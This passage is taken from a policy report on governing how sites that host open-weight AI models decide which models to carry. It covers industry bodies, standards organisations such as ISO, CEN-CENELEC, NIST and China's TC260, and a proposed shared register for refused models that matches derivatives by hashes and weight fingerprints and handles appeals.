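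Hosts could reduce the risk by agreeing only on the test. The industry body would publish each model's result, and each host would decide separately how to respond. European Commission guidelines from 2023 support this approach. They treat a standard as normally lawful if anyone affected can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, the standard is available on fair terms and nobody has to comply with it. A body that wants every host to refuse the same models would therefore take on more legal risk if it made its standard binding.

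### What industry does better than government

The best argument for an industry body is speed. Civitai began scanning its models' output within months of the first progress report, whereas the AI Act took years. An industry body could replace an outdated hacking test in weeks, but only if its members wanted to act. The Frontier Model Forum has published papers regularly for more than three years, but apparently none devoted to hosting.

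Hosts also know things that legislators would probably miss. For example, Civitai found that some models have a harmful ability that appears only with particular prompts, so a reviewer who looks at the name and sample pictures will not notice it. Moderators know which tags uploaders use to avoid detection, how often a removed model comes back, and what an extra check would cost. A regulator can ask for this information but will usually learn of a new trick later than the host.

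Through an industry agreement, hosts in several countries could also adopt the same rule on the same day, much as gene-synthesis companies have adopted a common protocol for screening orders. Companies do not always choose the weakest standard available. Z.AI, for example, endorsed stricter thresholds for open weights in its framework with Concordia AI.

These are good reasons to let industry design tests and procedures, but much weaker reasons to let it decide how much risk the public should bear.

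### What an industry body would need

An effective body would have to include the main hosts. If Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai joined but ModelScope did not, an uploader refused by the first three could still turn to a large host. Each host also has a reason to wait, because the first to adopt a strict rule may lose users to the rest. They could solve this by agreeing that the standard takes effect only once a named group of hosts has signed. Membership should also be open to small hosts, with fees based on revenue.

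Outside members need votes, not just invitations to meetings. They should include security researchers, people who represent victims of sexual deepfakes, and developers who rely on open models. If companies held seven of twelve seats and decisions took a simple majority, they could loosen a limit over everyone else's objections. The body could prevent this by requiring separate majorities of company members and outside members. It should also close its voting list well before each vote, so that nobody can pack a meeting as the steel companies did. Members should be barred from voting on their own models or a direct competitor's.

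Testing should be independent of the companies whose models are being tested, so the body should collect a levy from its members and assign laboratories itself. Worst-case tests of the major open-weight families would cost roughly $28 million a year, about 0.2% of what Nvidia agreed to pay for Hugging Face. Auditors would also have to examine the hosts by sampling their decisions and uploading harmless test files to see whether the promised checks run.

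Penalties should start small and increase. The body could first publish a host's failure and set a deadline for fixing it, then suspend the host's voting rights, and finally expel the host. Expulsion would matter more if payment companies, insurers or large customers required membership in their contracts. But the more a host needs membership to survive, the more closely competition authorities will examine an expulsion. The host should therefore get written reasons and a hearing conducted by people who do not work for its rivals.

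Finally, the hosts should ask competition authorities for their view before the standard takes effect. The US Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a planned agreement. The hosts should submit the actual test, limit and penalties, because they would learn little from a favourable answer about "safety cooperation" in general. Even with such a letter, a rejected uploader could still sue the hosts privately. Hosts that want full protection for a binding agreement to refuse models would need a law.

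## Standards written by standards organisations

Standards organisations specialise in writing technical rules that competing companies can all follow. The best-known international ones are ISO, whose standards range from shipping containers to food safety, and the IEC, which covers electrical technology. Their members are national bodies, such as the British Standards Institution, and each country has one vote. A company therefore can't win a vote by signing up hundreds of allies, the way the steel conduit makers did in 1980, though it can place employees on several national delegations.

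At their best, standards organisations produce tests that give the same result in any laboratory. The European toy standard, for example, uses a cylinder about 32 millimetres wide. A toy for children under three fails if a loose part fits entirely inside the cylinder, because a toddler could choke on it. Nobody has yet written a comparable test for deciding whether a host may carry an open-weight model.

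### From proposal to publication

ISO and the IEC write most of their AI standards together. If Britain proposed a standard method for testing whether a fine-tuned model could help someone make a biological weapon, the proposal would go through these steps:

| Step | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Countries vote on whether to start, and four or five must promise to send experts | 3 months |
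| Working draft | The experts write a first text | 6 to 12 months |
| Committee draft | Countries comment and the experts revise, sometimes more than once | 4 to 12 months |
| Enquiry | Countries vote on a nearly finished text and send further comments | 5 to 8 months |
| Final draft | Countries vote yes or no, unless the enquiry draft needed no technical changes | 2 to 3 months |
| Publication | Editors prepare the text for sale | 1 to 2 months |

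ISO lets committees choose a schedule of 18, 24 or 36 months, and a standard usually takes about three years to develop. At the rate RAND counted, developers would release about 83 families of open-weight models in that time. A committee that chose its biology questions in the first year might publish them after most leading models could already answer them. ISO normally reviews a published standard only every five years.

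Some of the time a standards organisation takes is useful, because experts from many countries read each draft and may notice mistakes that one company would miss. A round of outside comments could catch an error like the one in an early version of ProtocolQA, which overestimated models' abilities.

The voting rules also favour compromise. At the enquiry stage, two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must approve the draft, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. If 23 countries vote for a strict limit and nine vote against, the limit fails despite 72% support, because more than a quarter of the votes are negative. A handful of countries with large open-weight developers could therefore block a limit they disliked, or bargain it down. Few governments care strongly about the width of a cylinder, so this power matters much more when a draft could keep a country's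 leading model off every major host.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

Nobody has to follow an ISO standard just because ISO has published it. In the European Union, a standard can gain legal force by becoming a "harmonised standard". For toys, the process works as follows:

1. **Law.** The EU's legislators require that small children cannot swallow or inhale parts of a toy.
2. **Request.** The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, to write a standard that makes this requirement testable.
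3. **Drafting.** A committee chooses the cylinder and describes how to use it, and the national standards bodies vote.
4. **Publication.** The Commission checks that the standard meets its request and lists it in the EU's *Official Journal*.
5. **Presumption of conformity.** Authorities must then presume that a toy that meets the standard also meets the part of the law it covers. To stop the sale, they have to show that the toy is unsafe anyway.

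A manufacturer may prove a toy's safety without following the harmonised standard, but this is usually more expensive and less certain. Most companies therefore treat harmonised standards as if they were compulsory.

Article 40 of the AI Act extends this system to AI, including general-purpose models. The Commission could request a standard for testing models with systemic risk, and a developer that followed it would be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The standard could require developers to carry out worst-case fine-tuning before an open release, and a host could then ask for the results. Until such a standard exists, developers can use the voluntary Code of Practice.

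The presumption would not help the host, however, because it applies to duties under the AI Act, which fall mainly on developers and on companies that supply or use AI systems. The Digital Services Act does regulate hosts, but it only requires the Commission to promote voluntary standards on matters such as the format of complaints. EU lawmakers would first have to require hosts to check models for dangerous capabilities. A committee could then write the standard for those checks.

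In other countries, standards gain force mainly through contracts, procurement and references in ordinary laws. Many large customers refuse to buy cloud services from companies without a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the main information-security standard. A government could likewise refuse to buy from any host that ignored a model-safety standard. US federal agencies must generally use existing consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless using the existing ones would be impractical or unlawful. Texas's AI law protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with a recognised risk-management framework such as the one from NIST, the US government's standards institute.

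International standards can also reduce duplicate testing. World Trade Organization rules generally require governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist and are suitable. If Japan, Brazil and the EU all based their rules on the same ISO test, Hugging Face would need one test report instead of three, although each jurisdiction could still set a different limit.

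### Certificates for companies and tests for models

When a host asks about AI safety, the standard a company is most likely to mention is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its AI work. The organisation must write an AI policy, assess risks, consider how its systems affect people, keep records and correct its mistakes. An outside auditor examines the management system, issues a three-year certificate and normally returns every year to check the system.

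Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the auditor doesn't test whether a particular model is dangerous. If one developer decided to tolerate one expected death a year from its models and another decided to tolerate 100, both could be certified as long as they wrote down their criteria, applied them and kept proper records.

People make the same point about ISO 9001, the equivalent standard for quality management, with an old joke that a company could be certified for making concrete life jackets as long as it always followed the documented procedure.

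A host would face three other problems if it relied on such a certificate. Each certificate covers a limited scope, which might include a company's customer-service chatbot but not the division that releases open weights. The audit may have taken place before the model existed. Most uploaders of derivatives are individuals with no management system to certify, so a host that required certificates would exclude hobbyists without learning anything about their models.

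A certificate still has some value because a developer with good records can probably say which data it used and which version it tested, which gives a host more reason to trust its documentation. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, treats the standard as one part of a larger check. Its guidelines for model providers recommend yearly assessments by independent experts, using ISO/IEC 42001 alongside security standards and adding adversarial testing where it applies.

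A host could also get its own certificate, which would show that it has a process for deciding which models to carry. But two certified hosts could still make opposite decisions about the same model. To make their decisions consistent, they need a product standard, which sets requirements for the model, or at least a test-method standard, which specifies how to measure it. The toy cylinder combines a test method with a limit. ISO/IEC 42001 contains neither a test method nor a limit for AI models.

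### Current work at ISO and IEC, CEN-CENELEC and NIST

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, began work in 2018 and has published standards on terminology, data quality, risk management and assessing how AI affects people. In 2025 it published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the companies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. It is also developing a series on testing AI systems. One part covers red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. That part could eventually give hosts a common vocabulary for test reports, but it would not define which scores are too high.

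JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing the harmonised standards for the AI Act. In May 2023 the Commission requested standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. JTC 21 missed the deadline, and the first of the main drafts, on quality management, reached public enquiry only in October 2025. That month CEN and CENELEC agreed to let a small group finish the most delayed drafts, and to publish standards after a successful enquiry without a separate final vote. They hoped to have the standards available by the end of 2026. Partly because of these delays, the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

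The standards would not have helped hosts much even if they had arrived on time. The ten subjects concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls medical devices. The request did not cover releasing open weights or hosting other people's models.

One cause of the delay is that JTC 21 had to write much of the material from scratch instead of adapting existing ISO texts. ISO/IEC standards mostly treat risk as a threat to an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A committee on model hosting would face the same difficulty, because the people at risk from a biological weapon or a sexual deepfake are mostly not the host's customers.

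NIST is a government agency, so it writes guidance itself after public consultation, which is generally faster than a vote among countries. Its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. It recommends that "organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented", a step that Barrett and colleagues develop into more detailed advice for developers. When a system presents catastrophic risks, the framework recommends halting development and deployment "until risks can be sufficiently managed", but it doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe must be or what would count as sufficient.

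NIST's draft guidelines on the misuse of powerful general models deal more directly with open weights. The second draft, from January 2025, discusses open models, recommends considering marginal risk, and describes what those in the supply chain other than the original developer can do. In January 2026 NIST published a separate draft on how to run and report automated benchmark tests of language models. A host could use it to check whether a developer had reported the details needed to repeat a test. Neither draft sets a limit for hosts to apply.

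NIST is also testing a way to speed up formal standards through its "zero drafts" project. Its staff collect comments and write a fairly complete text, then offer it to a standards organisation as a starting point. This could save much of the year that experts spend on a first draft, but it wouldn't shorten the time that countries need to vote on it.

### What China's TC260 asks of open-source communities

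China has addressed open-source communities more directly than the other standard setters have. Its National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026.

TC260 is a state-run committee under China's national standards agency. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the state news agency's website, says that TC260 prepared the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, with help from research institutes, companies and the regulator's own technical centre. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) simply attributes the framework to the Chinese government. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on the previous version, argues that the regulator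 uses TC260's yearly updates to keep its influence over AI policy.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists weaknesses in both closed and open models. Outsiders find a closed model's safeguards hard to audit because its developer designs them alone. With an open model, people can remove the safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy at once.

Tse and colleagues describe three things that TC260 wants from model providers and open-source communities. (They call the document version 2.0 in their text but cite version 3.0.) TC260 wants them to:

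- develop shared rules;
- tell users about the risks and security responsibilities that come with a downloaded model;
- specify which uses of open-weight models are prohibited.

A host such as ModelScope could act on this quickly by adding a standard risk notice and a list of banned uses to every model page. But a notice doesn't prevent misuse. Tse and colleagues also cite research showing that restrictions on an original model often disappear when people upload derivatives of it. A host could partly fix this second problem by automatically copying the original model's restrictions to each declared derivative.

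None of the three requests includes a capability limit or a test, so two hosts could follow all three and still disagree about whether to carry a model. More detailed rules may follow. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* reports that a Chinese action plan on global AI governance proposed "technical safety guidelines for open source communities" and shared platforms for safety tests that different countries would recognise.

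央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio, quotes Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's technical centre. He said that China urgently needed routine professional testing to detect poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safeguards. Li Yangchun, of a research institute that helped write the framework, described an assessment system that combines companies' own tests, third-party verification and regulators' spot checks. Hosts elsewhere could copy that system, because the spot checks give companies a reason to test honestly.

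TC260 can write precise tests when the regulator needs them. Its 2024 requirements for public chatbots called for a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of them. Many of the forbidden subjects were political. The test works only for a company that controls its chatbot, so TC260 would have to write a different one for hosts.

TC260 is close enough to the Chinese government to revise its framework every year, as it has done since 2024, and companies in China have good reason to follow it. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls TC260 the country's most influential AI standards body. But a foreign host could not assume that the committee's decisions were about safety alone, and the committee is poorly placed to resist if the government wants a limit that suits Chinese developers.

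### Whether private committees should decide how much harm is acceptable

Outside China, most standards organisations are private or largely independent of government, which raises the opposite concern, that unelected committees would decide how much danger the public should live with. A committee that chooses the width of the cylinder used to test toys for small parts also decides how much risk of choking to accept. A committee that set a limit on AI models' scores in biology tests would be making the same kind of decision.

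Those members often work for companies that the standard will affect. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of JTC 21 in January 2025. It found that 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. The committee does not publish a full membership list, so these figures may be somewhat inaccurate. They also don't show that the companies acted together, and a seller of closed models and a publisher of open ones would probably disagree about hosting. But neither has much reason to represent people whom a model is used against, such as a woman whose photograph someone has put into an image editor.

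Much of the imbalance is due to money. A large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for three years, while a small charity usually can't. The EU subsidises groups that represent consumers, workers and small businesses. These groups can comment on drafts, but only the national standards bodies vote.

In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects. This weakened one defence of the system, that standards are voluntary and companies may prove compliance in other ways. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused because the standards organisations own the copyright and sell the texts. The court found an overriding public interest in disclosing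 the standards, because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them and of others.

Private organisations can still write such standards and keep their copyright after the ruling, but a committee whose text is part of the law can't easily claim to be giving only technical advice.

A better reply is to let legislators choose the acceptable level of risk and limit the committee to measuring it. The Commission can refuse to list a standard that falls short of the law, and a member state or the European Parliament can object to one that it has listed. Özcan and colleagues would instead have safety institutes, outside experts and international bodies define safety thresholds, and governments turn the results into policy. This would let people who understand the tests choose the limit, but they would lack a public mandate to do so.

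The limit is hard to separate from the test, because the test can make the limit much weaker than it looks. EU law allows a cigarette to emit at most 10 milligrams of tar and requires laboratories to measure this by an ISO method. The method uses a smoking machine that leaves open the tiny ventilation holes in the filter, which smokers partly cover with their fingers and lips. When the Dutch public health institute taped the holes shut, it measured at least twice as much tar in almost every brand. The tobacco industry had long been heavily represented on the ISO committee responsible for the method.

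A committee could weaken a limit on AI models in the same way by testing the models with their refusals intact. The law should therefore also set the few testing conditions that matter most, such as the removal of refusals and the size of the adversary's budget. A private committee can then reasonably choose the rest.

### What standards organisations would need

The mandate to the committee should set the acceptable level of risk as a number and state the conditions under which it applies. For example, the law might require that an image editor not undress an identifiable person in more than 1 in 100 attempts, even after a user has removed any filters that come with the weights. The committee would then choose the test pictures and requests, and decide what counts as a successful attempt.

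Standards organisations could update tests faster by keeping the stable parts of a standard, such as the rules for reporting and retesting, separate from the test questions, which go out of date quickly. ISO does something similar with its two-letter country codes. A small maintenance agency updates the list when a country changes its name, so ISO doesn't have to vote on the whole standard again. An agency for model tests could replace outdated questions within weeks. To prevent it from quietly changing the limit, the rules should require it to publish its reasons and let national bodies challenge a change. A committee could also begin with a less formal document, such as a CEN workshop agreement, which the participants can finish in about a year. Fewer people would have checked it, so lawmakers should be slower to give it legal force.

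**Agreed test methods.** Small details of a test, such as the number of attempts, decide which models pass. Under the limit of 1 in 100, a laboratory might try 100 pictures and pass any editor that undresses no more than one person. An editor that undresses people 3% of the time would still have about a 19% chance of passing by luck. If the laboratory tried 1,000 pictures and allowed ten successes, the same editor would almost never pass. A standard has to fix the number of attempts, or uploaders will look for the laboratory that makes the fewest.

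To accredit a laboratory, a national accreditation body examines whether it is competent to perform a particular test. The standard it usually applies, ISO/IEC 17025, requires laboratories to validate their methods, estimate their margins of error and compare their results with those of other laboratories. Comparing results would be especially important for worst-case tests, because the score depends on how well the laboratory fine-tunes the model.

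For example, five laboratories might test the same model on the same budget and report scores of 41%, 44%, 46%, 53% and 57%. If the limit were 54%, only the laboratory that reported 57% would fail the model. The others might have been less skilled at drawing out the model's abilities, so the accreditation body should find out what that laboratory did before it trusts any of the five. Very few laboratories could run the biology tests today, so government safety institutes would probably have to run them until more laboratories were ready.

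**Free access to the text.** ISO/IEC 42001 costs roughly 200 Swiss francs, and standards often refer to others that readers must also buy. If a hosting standard relied on nine more at the same price, a hobbyist would have to pay about 2,000 francs to learn why a host had refused a model. Standards organisations depend on these sales, and ISO and the IEC sued the Commission in 2024 to protect their copyright after it released some of their texts. A government that makes hosts follow a standard should therefore pay to make it free to read. The published text should include the limit, the method and some harmless sample questions. As with government tests, the real questions should stay secret, partly because developers could train a model to do badly on them.

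## Carrying one decision to every host and every copy

Suppose a common standard exists, and an invented open-weight model called Heron has failed its biology test. As in the earlier example, four hosts carry the model, and each also carries 3,000 derivatives. All four have agreed to act on the result, or a law requires them to. Seven things then have to happen:

1. The tester identifies the exact files that failed.
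2. Hosts find other copies and derivatives.
3. Every host receives the same notice.
4. Each host stops the downloads.
5. Someone records the reasons.
6. Uploaders can appeal.
7. Every host reverses any mistake.

Finding the derivatives is the hardest part, because many of them have nothing on their pages to connect them to Heron.

### Exact copies

A host can recognise an exact copy of a file by its cryptographic hash. As Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* explains, a program calculates this fixed-length string of characters from the whole file. The tester would publish the hashes of Heron's weight files, and each host would search its records for them. Hosts can safely automate this search because two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical.

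Hash matching fails as soon as anyone changes the file. Changing a single digit produces a completely different hash, so comparing hashes cannot show that two files are nearly the same. Compressing a model leaves most of its abilities intact but changes almost every number in its weights, so the compressed copy gets an unrelated hash. Fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or converting it to a different file format also produces an unrelated hash.

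Companies that search for banned pictures also use looser "perceptual" hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes a picture. Models need an equivalent.

### Fingerprints of a model's weights

The easiest way to find a derivative is to check which parent its uploader named. Hugging Face has a field for this, but it is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement that more than 60% of models on the site document no parent, though some of these are originals with no parent to name. If the same share of Heron's 12,000 derivatives documented no parent, a search of that field would find fewer than 4,800 of them.

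A fingerprint can reveal that two models are related even when their uploaders did not declare it. Training starts from random weights, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, even if they behave alike. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool therefore samples weights from the same positions in two models and measures how closely they match, along with broader patterns in each layer. Similarity to the original Mistral 7B model was 0.998 for a compressed copy and 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

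The tool reads at most 300 megabytes of a typical 15-gigabyte model and takes about two minutes. At that speed, 100 computers could scan Hugging Face's 3 million models in six weeks.

In a test on real models, the tool picked the correct parent for all 13 derivatives and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between models from different families. These are good results, but the test was small. No errors in 107 comparisons is consistent with a true error rate of almost 3%, which could mean more than 80,000 false alarms if a host compared 3 million models with Heron. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake such a tool can make, so they designed theirs to give no verdict when the evidence is ambiguous.

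Other researchers have had similar success. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) perfectly separated descendants from unrelated models, though the language models in their main test were tiny. They also correctly classified ten public models as related or unrelated to Llama 2. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models and could distinguish those with a shared base from those that only belonged to the same series. Fingerprints should therefore catch most ordinary re-uploads. They are less reliable against someone who tries to hide a model's origin, and researchers have already defeated some that were thought robust.

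Comparing weights also misses distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate another model's answers. The new model may learn some of Heron's dangerous skills without sharing any of its weights. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares models' outputs instead, which can suggest a relationship even after distillation. But a match would only be a lead, and someone would still have to test the new model.

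### Which relatives the decision covers

If Heron failed a worst-case test, hosts can reasonably presume that its derivatives would fail too, because someone with the budget the test assumed could probably retrain a derivative to recover any skill it had lost.

Suppose instead that Heron passed, and the only model that failed was a derivative whose maker had trained it extensively on virology. Heron and its other derivatives are related to that model but did not get that training, so hosts should leave them up. To apply the decision correctly, hosts need to know which models are related and which came first.

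Thakur and Khoury's method can't tell which model is the parent and which is the child. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole family trees. Fine-tuning makes a model assign a higher probability to its training examples, and models derived from it keep some of that increase. Using the actual training examples, they identified the correct parent 74% of the time across 25 small trees. Guessing would have been right about 17% of the time in trees of seven models.

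That is much better than chance, but it would still give a host the wrong parent for about one model in four. Ogawa and colleagues also assumed that they had every model in the tree and knew every task developers had used for fine-tuning, assumptions that would rarely hold for a host. Upload dates would settle many of the doubtful cases, since a parent is usually uploaded before its child.

A merged model has several parents, and Bin Adil and Aamir could sometimes work out how much each one contributed. For one merge whose maker had published shares of 36%, 34% and 30%, they recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. However, their method needs a list of possible parents to start from. Even correct shares do not show whether a merge that is 10% Heron kept Heron's knowledge of biology, so a host should ask for the merge to be tested instead of removing it automatically.

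A neutral body should make these comparisons. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a similarity of 0.927 between a Huawei model and one of Alibaba's, while unrelated pairs usually scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model was a derivative, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party was able to rerun the analysis.

### How restrictions disappear from model pages

Hosts would have less to investigate if each derivative's page repeated the restrictions on its parent, but most pages do not. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025. They used tags, descriptions and model names to find 1,033,781 links between a model and its parent. They then used software to search the licences for bans on harmful uses, such as surveillance or malware. In a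 sample they had checked separately, the software found 91% of the restrictive licences, and 96% of the licences it flagged were restrictive.

They identified 1,916 original models with such restrictions and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten rounds of modification. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 rounds. At that rate, about 12% would still show one after four rounds.

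Xu and colleagues also checked whether the public could use a model's licence and those of its ancestors to work out which terms applied to it. This was possible for 38% of models after one round. The share rose above half at some points in the next three rounds, then fell to 9% by the seventh. They call seven rounds the "governance horizon", beyond which at least 80% of models lack enough public evidence to work out their terms.

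A restriction may still be legally binding after it disappears from a page. Xu and colleagues could also trace only those derivatives whose pages gave some clue to their parent. But a safety warning on Heron's page would probably disappear in the same way, because each new uploader would have to copy it. Restrictions also disappear when people build models into applications. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that machine-learning licences designed to prohibit uses such as surveillance survived only 4.2% of the steps from a model to an application.

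Xu and colleagues simulated hosts automatically copying restrictions from parent models to derivatives with missing licence information. When hosts applied this rule to fewer than half of those derivatives, the horizon stayed at seven rounds, partly because many model families have no known terms to copy. Under a stricter rule, every uploader had to declare terms, and models were treated as restricted if no ancestor had known terms. The average horizon rose to 8.5 rounds when hosts enforced the stricter rule for half of the models, and to 19.8 when they enforced it for three-quarters.

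Restrictions lasted longer on PyPI, the main collection of Python software, where each package lists the others it needs in a form that software can read. Licences there became less restrictive at first, but the trend then levelled off. Hosts should therefore require uploaders to name a model's parents in a standard field, and keep safety decisions in a central register that uploaders cannot edit.

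### What lists of banned images can teach hosts

Internet companies already share lists of hashes of banned material. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit led by technology companies, runs a database that held about 2.3 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items of terrorist content at the end of 2024 (GIFCT, 2025). GitHub, which hosts AI models, joined the forum in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

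Charities maintain similar lists of child abuse images. The best known are the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain. At the IWF, a person grades every image and a separate team checks the grading, according to its *All-time hash data*. Meta keeps lists for its own services.

| List | Who adds entries | Who checks them | Errors found |
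|---|---|---|---|
| GIFCT, terrorist content | Member companies | Other members, who had commented on about 2% of hashes | Few, since nearly all comments agreed with the entry |
| NCMEC, child abuse images | NCMEC | An outside auditor | 59 among 538,922 entries |
| Meta, content that breaks its rules | Meta's reviewers | Meta, using alerts and appeals | A political cartoon, among others |

NCMEC's audit is worth copying. The auditor, Concentrix (2024), had its moderators review every image and video twice, and they flagged 59. They decided that 50 of these did not meet the legal definition of child pornography. The other nine were cartoons, damaged videos or pictures in which they could not tell whether the person was a child. NCMEC removed all 59 within five working days.

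Meta handled its mistake much worse. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes how a reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence to a list of images to remove, and software then removed copies across Facebook. The board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that 210 of 215 appeals had succeeded while the cartoon stayed on the list. The appeals had triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but Meta still had not taken the cartoon off the list a month later, when the board raised the case.

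A register of banned models could copy the double review and the outside audit. It could also take more care over each entry, because developers release only a few dozen major open-weight families a year, whereas the Internet Watch Foundation added 317,101 images and videos in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

Other features of GIFCT's system would work less well for models. GIFCT lets each member decide what to do about a match. This reduces the competition-law risk of a joint refusal, but it would leave hosts as inconsistent as before. Members also delete some of the original files they hashed, so nobody can re-examine them. A model register should keep a secure copy of each banned model for retesting.

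Hosts should agree on one fingerprint format before they build the register. Companies that search for abuse videos adopted different formats, and their databases could not translate between them automatically, according to Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM*.

### The notice and the host's response

The register would send every host the same notice. For Heron, it might read:

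> This is version 1 of entry 27. It covers all of Heron's weight files, whose hashes are attached, and any exact copies, compressed copies and fine-tuned derivatives. Heron failed the biology test by scoring 61%, above the limit of 54%. Hosts must stop downloads within 24 hours and keep the files. The laboratory's report is attached, without the test questions. Uploaders may appeal to the register within six months. The register will review this entry after twelve months.

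How a host responds should depend on the strength of the match:

| Evidence | What the host does |
|---|---|
| The hash is identical | Stops downloads automatically |
| The uploader names Heron as the parent | Stops downloads and tells the uploader why |
| Only the fingerprint matches | Suspends downloads while a person checks the evidence |
| The model is a merge or may be distilled | Asks for a test, and suspends downloads if the danger is severe |

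A 24-hour deadline would be shorter than the time platforms currently take to remove abuse images. In 2024 they took about three days on average after a notice from NCMEC, according to the Integrity Institute's *Integrity Case Study*. Each host should also report what it found and when it acted, so that whoever runs the register can follow up with hosts that did nothing.

The host should tell each affected uploader which entry applies and what evidence connects the model to it. For a fingerprint match, the host could use Bin Adil and Aamir's cautious wording and say that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" Heron. This wording does not accuse the uploader of hiding anything.

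### Appeals and corrections

Uploaders may appeal for different reasons, which need different responses. If a hobbyist argues that her model does not descend from Heron, the register's staff can rerun the comparison within days. If Heron's developer disputes the score, a second laboratory should repeat the test, because even a fairly good test can flag more harmless models than dangerous ones. If the developer argues that newer models already offer the same abilities, the standard setter should decide whether the risk is acceptable.

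When an appeal succeeds, the register's operator must correct the entry as well as the individual case. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta re-examine entries with many successful appeals, limit how long a correction takes and publish its error rates. Meta later said in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it was testing a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find wrong entries. A model register could automatically suspend fingerprint matching for an entry after three successful appeals against it. This rule would have stopped the removals of the cartoon long before the 210th successful appeal.

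The register would then send the correction to every host. Each host would restore the models it had blocked because of the entry and cancel any penalties on the uploaders' accounts. If Heron's result was wrong, hosts might have to restore 12,004 models. They can restore a model only if they have kept its files, so the notice requires them to stop downloads without deleting anything. Models that are illegal to possess, such as those made to produce child abuse images, need a different procedure.

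### Hosts abroad and file-sharing networks

If all four hosts refuse a model, its uploader can try a fifth in another country. ModelScope operates from China, and a Western register could not force it to act. European authorities have some leverage over ModelScope because Alibaba, which runs it, does business in the EU. They have much less over a small foreign host with no European customers or assets.

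Voluntary cooperation is more likely for harms that most governments want to prevent. INHOPE's *Annual Report 2025* describes a network of 57 hotlines in 52 countries that exchanged more than 4.7 million records of suspected child abuse material in 2025. China has as much reason as other countries to fear a biological attack, so ModelScope might accept a register limited to such dangers.

Governments would not agree about a model that mocks a president. If a host obeyed every foreign entry in the register, the strictest government would decide what everyone could download. The register should therefore have a short international list for harms that governments agree on, and separate national lists that hosts apply only to users in each country. Some users will get around national blocks, but that is better than letting one country censor models everywhere.

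File-sharing networks are harder to control. On BitTorrent, users' computers send pieces of a file directly to one another, so no company holds a central copy to delete. In March 2023, about a week after Meta announced its first Llama model for approved researchers, someone leaked the weights over BitTorrent. Search engines can remove links to such files, and a file becomes unavailable if everyone stops sharing it, but a register cannot ensure that either happens.

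### Whether removal helps once copies exist

The Llama leak and the re-uploading of Civitai's deleted models fit Gomes's objection that restrictions push models into less governed places. But neither case shows how many people use those copies, or whether more would have used the models if they had stayed on the original host.

The main argument for removal is that many people use only what they can find easily. People who submitted pictures to AI Forensics' experimental Spaces didn't have to download anything and needed little technical skill. If Hugging Face closed every Space that undresses people, users would have to find another service or run a model themselves, and some would probably give up. Bengio and colleagues also think that removal deters many casual users, but nobody seems to have directly measured how much a model's use falls after hosts remove it.

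Some indirect evidence comes from film piracy. After British courts made internet providers block The Pirate Bay in 2012, economists found no increase in the use of legal services, because people moved to other pirate sites. When providers blocked 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014, use of legal services rose. People may behave differently when they look for AI models, but these results suggest removal works better when all the major hosts act together.

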